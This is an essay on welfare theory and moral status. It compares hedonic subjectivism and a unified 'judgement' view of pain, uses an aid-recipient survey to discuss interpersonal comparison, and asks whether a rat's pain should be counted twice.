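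Eva's case is persuasive, but perhaps because so little is at stake. She picked up her opinion as a child and has apparently never thought about it. Suppose instead that a Vulcan has spent forty years on a vaccine because she has concluded that nothing else she could do matters as much, and a fire destroys her work. It is harder to deny that this is a misfortune for her. Pallies could say that we are responding to the value of the vaccine, or to the badness of failing at something important, rather than to her opinion of it. He chose a walk in the park as his example to exclude these other values. But it's hard to think of a project that someone could reasonably care about so much if it had no value apart from her caring.

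### If pleasure and displeasure are fundamental

Some philosophers think that judgements matter only when feelings are involved. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that a being can have moral status only if it is capable of affective consciousness, such as feeling pleasure or displeasure. Chalmers tentatively thinks that being conscious is enough. They agree that philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences, lack moral status. Smithies argues that we can't explain why zombies lack it without also denying it to Vulcans, who are conscious but have no affective feelings.

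Pallies defends a theory of welfare, hedonic subjectivism, that also gives feelings the central role. On this theory, your attitude towards something makes it good for you if and only if you are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for you if and only if you are disposed to take displeasure in it. The theory differs from hedonism because the things themselves, and not only the feelings, are good or bad for you. Suppose a dog takes pleasure in having its owner nearby. If the owner leaves and a recording of her voice fools the dog, a hedonist would say the dog has lost nothing as long as it feels just as good. According to hedonic subjectivism, it has lost something that was good for it.

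On these views, animals that can feel pleasure and displeasure already have what matters most, and calling their feelings judgements wouldn't raise their standing. If pain is a judgement, it is one of the few that matter directly, and it matters because it is unpleasant. On St. Jules's unified theory, pain would instead matter because, like the Vulcan's belief, it is a way for something to appear bad. Both explanations support helping a burnt rat, so we have reason to choose between them only when considering beings like Vulcans.

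### Comparing one individual's judgements with another's

A drawback of unifying welfare is that it is very hard to compare how much things matter to different people when they matter as judgements. St. Jules illustrates this with a survey by the research organisation IDinsight. *Lessons from applying value of statistical life and alternate methods* reports that the survey covered 1,820 people on low incomes in four regions of Ghana and Kenya in 2019, whose average consumption was $329 per person. According to *Measuring people's preferences*, IDinsight wanted to find out how people who might benefit from aid compare saving lives with giving cash. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had relied largely on its own staff's judgements.

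According to St. Jules, the survey asked people to choose between saving a child's life and giving cash to the community. He reports that 38% still preferred to save the child when the alternative was $10 million, the largest amount offered and about 30,000 times the average consumption. Of the 62% who switched to cash at a lower amount, 54% did so below $30,000, which is about a third of all respondents. Some respondents said that income and death can't be compared morally.

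Suppose Kofi would give up saving the child only if the community got $10 million, and Ama would do so if it got $20,000. This could be because the child's life matters 500 times as much to Kofi as to Ama, while a dollar for the community matters equally to both. It could also be because a dollar matters 500 times as much to Ama, while the child's life matters equally to both.

A different survey design wouldn't remove this problem. If a function *u* represents how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, then *au* + *b* represents the same preferences equally well, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. People's choices don't determine *a*, so we have to choose a value for each person before we can compare them. The survey can still help charities. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* reports that people consistently gave more weight to saving young children, and estimates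 that they valued saving a child under five between 1.1 and 1.9 times as much as saving an older one. But any average of people's answers depends on how much we decide each person's answer should count.

We could give everyone the same scale, with 0 for the worst life they could have and 1 for the best. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which may be false. For example, people with young children tend to be less willing to give up years of life for better health, probably because they value those years more for their children's sake. If we used this scale for a rat, it would imply that the difference between its best and worst lives matters as much as the difference between ours. We might reach that conclusion after studying rats, but we shouldn't get it from our choice of scale.

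Feelings seem easier to compare. St. Jules suggests comparing them by their immediate effects in the mind, such as their hold on attention. A pain would still have these effects if it were a judgement. But if pains matter only because of what they share with the Vulcan's calm beliefs, their hold on attention may be irrelevant to how much they matter, just as the loudness of a shout is irrelevant to whether its words are true. St. Jules therefore warns that unification could count against comparing even feelings, at least between very different beings.

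In *Welfare and moral weights*, his summary of the series that includes both essays, he says that comparisons become vaguer the more two beings differ. He also argues for measuring animals' welfare in human units, because our own case gives us the concepts of welfare that we directly value. The choice of units can matter a great deal. Suppose you think a hen's pain is equally likely to matter as much as a similar human pain or a hundredth as much. Human units then favour the hen. If a human pain counts as 1, the hen's pain has an expected value of (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.5. If the hen's pain counts as 1, the human pain has an expected value of (1 + 100)/2, or 50.5, which makes the hen's pain seem worth only about a fiftieth as much.

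### Does a pain count twice?

If feelings and judgements both matter, and the rat's pain is both, we might carelessly count it twice, once as a feeling and once as a judgement. On the identity reading, this would be a mistake because the feeling and the judgement are the same state. On the causal reading, the rat's pain and its belief about the plate are separate states, and the belief may last for days, so we can count each of them once.

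If being unpleasant just *is* judging something to be bad, then no pain could have one feature without the other, and the second would give us no further reason to care about the pain. By contrast, a theft can be wrong for two separate reasons, because it harms the victim and because it breaks a promise, since not all thefts break promises.

We also have to distinguish a pain from what it is about. A hedonist counts the rat's pain as bad for it. Someone who thinks welfare depends on whether things are as we want them to be counts the burn, which the rat judges to be bad. Pallies would count both, because he thinks displeasure and the things we take displeasure in are both bad for us. This isn't double counting, since a nerve injury can cause pain without a burn, and a painkiller can end the pain without healing the burn. But Pallies also suspects that all displeasure is partly directed at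 itself. If so, the rat takes displeasure in its own pain, and we mustn't count that pain twice, once for being unpleasant and once for being something the rat finds unpleasant. Pallies avoids this by offering the two as alternative explanations of why displeasure is bad.

The distinction also affects how we should treat an injured animal, such as a rat with a burn. If only the pain matters, a perfect painkiller does everything we could want except prevent later pain. If the rat also judges the burn to be bad, the drug may remove that judgement without giving the rat what it wanted. St. Jules similarly says that if someone altered your brain to make you satisfied with a life you now think is terrible, your original preference would still count as frustrated. A rat's pain may be too brief and simple a judgement for this to apply, but if it does apply, healing the burn is worth more to the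 rat than numbing it.

Counting every pain twice wouldn't change how a rat's pain compares with a similar pain in a person, but it would change how both compare with people's plans. Suppose a rat's pain and a person's pain each count for 10 points, and the person also has a plan that counts for 30. The rat then has 10 of the 50 points, or 20%. If we mistakenly count both pains twice, the rat has 20 of 70, or about 29%, although its pain hasn't got any worse.
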